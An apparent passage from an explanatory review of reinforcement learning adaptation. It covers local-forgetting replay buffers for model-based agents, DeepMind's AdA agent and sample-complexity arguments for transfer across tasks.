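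Wan and colleagues avoided both problems with a simpler method, a modified version of linear Dyna. This older algorithm describes each state with a few active features, so learning about one state affects predictions for only a few others. The modified version adapted almost perfectly on the hill task, but when they replaced its linear functions with neural networks, it failed at every buffer size they tried.

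### Deleting old data only where new data arrive

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) solved the dilemma in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* by changing which transitions the buffer deletes. When an ordinary buffer is full, it deletes its oldest transition, wherever in the environment that transition came from. Their buffer deletes the oldest transition near the newly added one, once that neighbourhood contains more than a set number of transitions. New data from goal 1 then replace old data from goal 1, and data from the rest of the environment stay. Like the separate histories of Maity and colleagues, this method keeps old data wherever new data have not replaced them, but it does not use a statistical test for change.

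The buffer must measure how close states are to each other, and comparing pixels does this poorly for camera images. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on data from random actions. It places two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other, and random pairs further apart. They kept this network fixed after training.

With the new buffer, the neural version of Dyna passed the test on the hill task, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed it on the arm task. On the hill task, the new buffer held about 30,000 transitions at the end, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer, which still failed. On a small grid with image inputs, two large ordinary buffers reached near-optimal performance while they held both enough new data from goal 1 and old data from elsewhere, but performance fell as the old data dropped out.

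These experiments isolate one ability by placing the agent next to the change, so it never has to search for it, and by changing only the rewards. If transitions changed too, neighbouring states might stop being neighbours, and the agent would have to keep updating its measure of distance. Reaching a target in the arm task takes only about 25 actions, and longer tasks require more accurate planning. MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all date from 2020 or earlier, so their failures are better evidence about the mechanism than about how well newer agents adapt.

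### Agents that learn how to adapt

Another approach is to train an agent on so many tasks that it learns how to adapt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes DeepMind's AdA, an agent that solves unfamiliar tasks in simulated 3D worlds within minutes, about as fast as people do. AdA tests hypotheses about how a new world works and then uses what it has found. It can also learn from a recorded first-person demonstration.

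The Adaptive Agents Team attribute AdA's ability to adapt to its training on a vast range of tasks that vary smoothly, its large attention-based memory for recent experience, and an automatic curriculum that kept selecting tasks at the edge of its ability. During a new task, AdA's network weights stay fixed and only the contents of its memory change. It therefore doesn't have to stop for training while the environment changes, and new experience cannot overwrite what its weights encode.

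Such speed is consistent with the N/ε² lower bound, because the bound applies to algorithms that must succeed wherever the best action is. In the hard environments of Zurek and Chen, one action among 891 state-action pairs is slightly better than the rest. If this action was at the loading bay in every training building, an agent trained on those buildings would have to test only the nine candidates there, which would take about a hundredth of the samples. But if the better action is somewhere else in a new building, the agent may never try it.

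If the action is instead hidden at random among all 891 pairs in each training building, the agent needs about as many samples in each new building as the bound requires, no matter how many buildings it has trained on. So the number of training tasks matters less than what they share with each other and with the new task. If the training buildings had only five possible layouts, for instance, the agent could learn to recognise the right one, as the robot with five known models does.

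The total number of samples can still be enormous, because the agent uses most of them before it starts the new task. Suppose training takes 4 billion samples and reduces the number needed for each new building from 4 million to 400. Training then saves samples overall only after about 1,000 buildings. Malik and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, training can take exponentially many samples. But if the training samples come from a cheap simulator and the others from a real building, an engineer may find training worthwhile after far fewer buildings.
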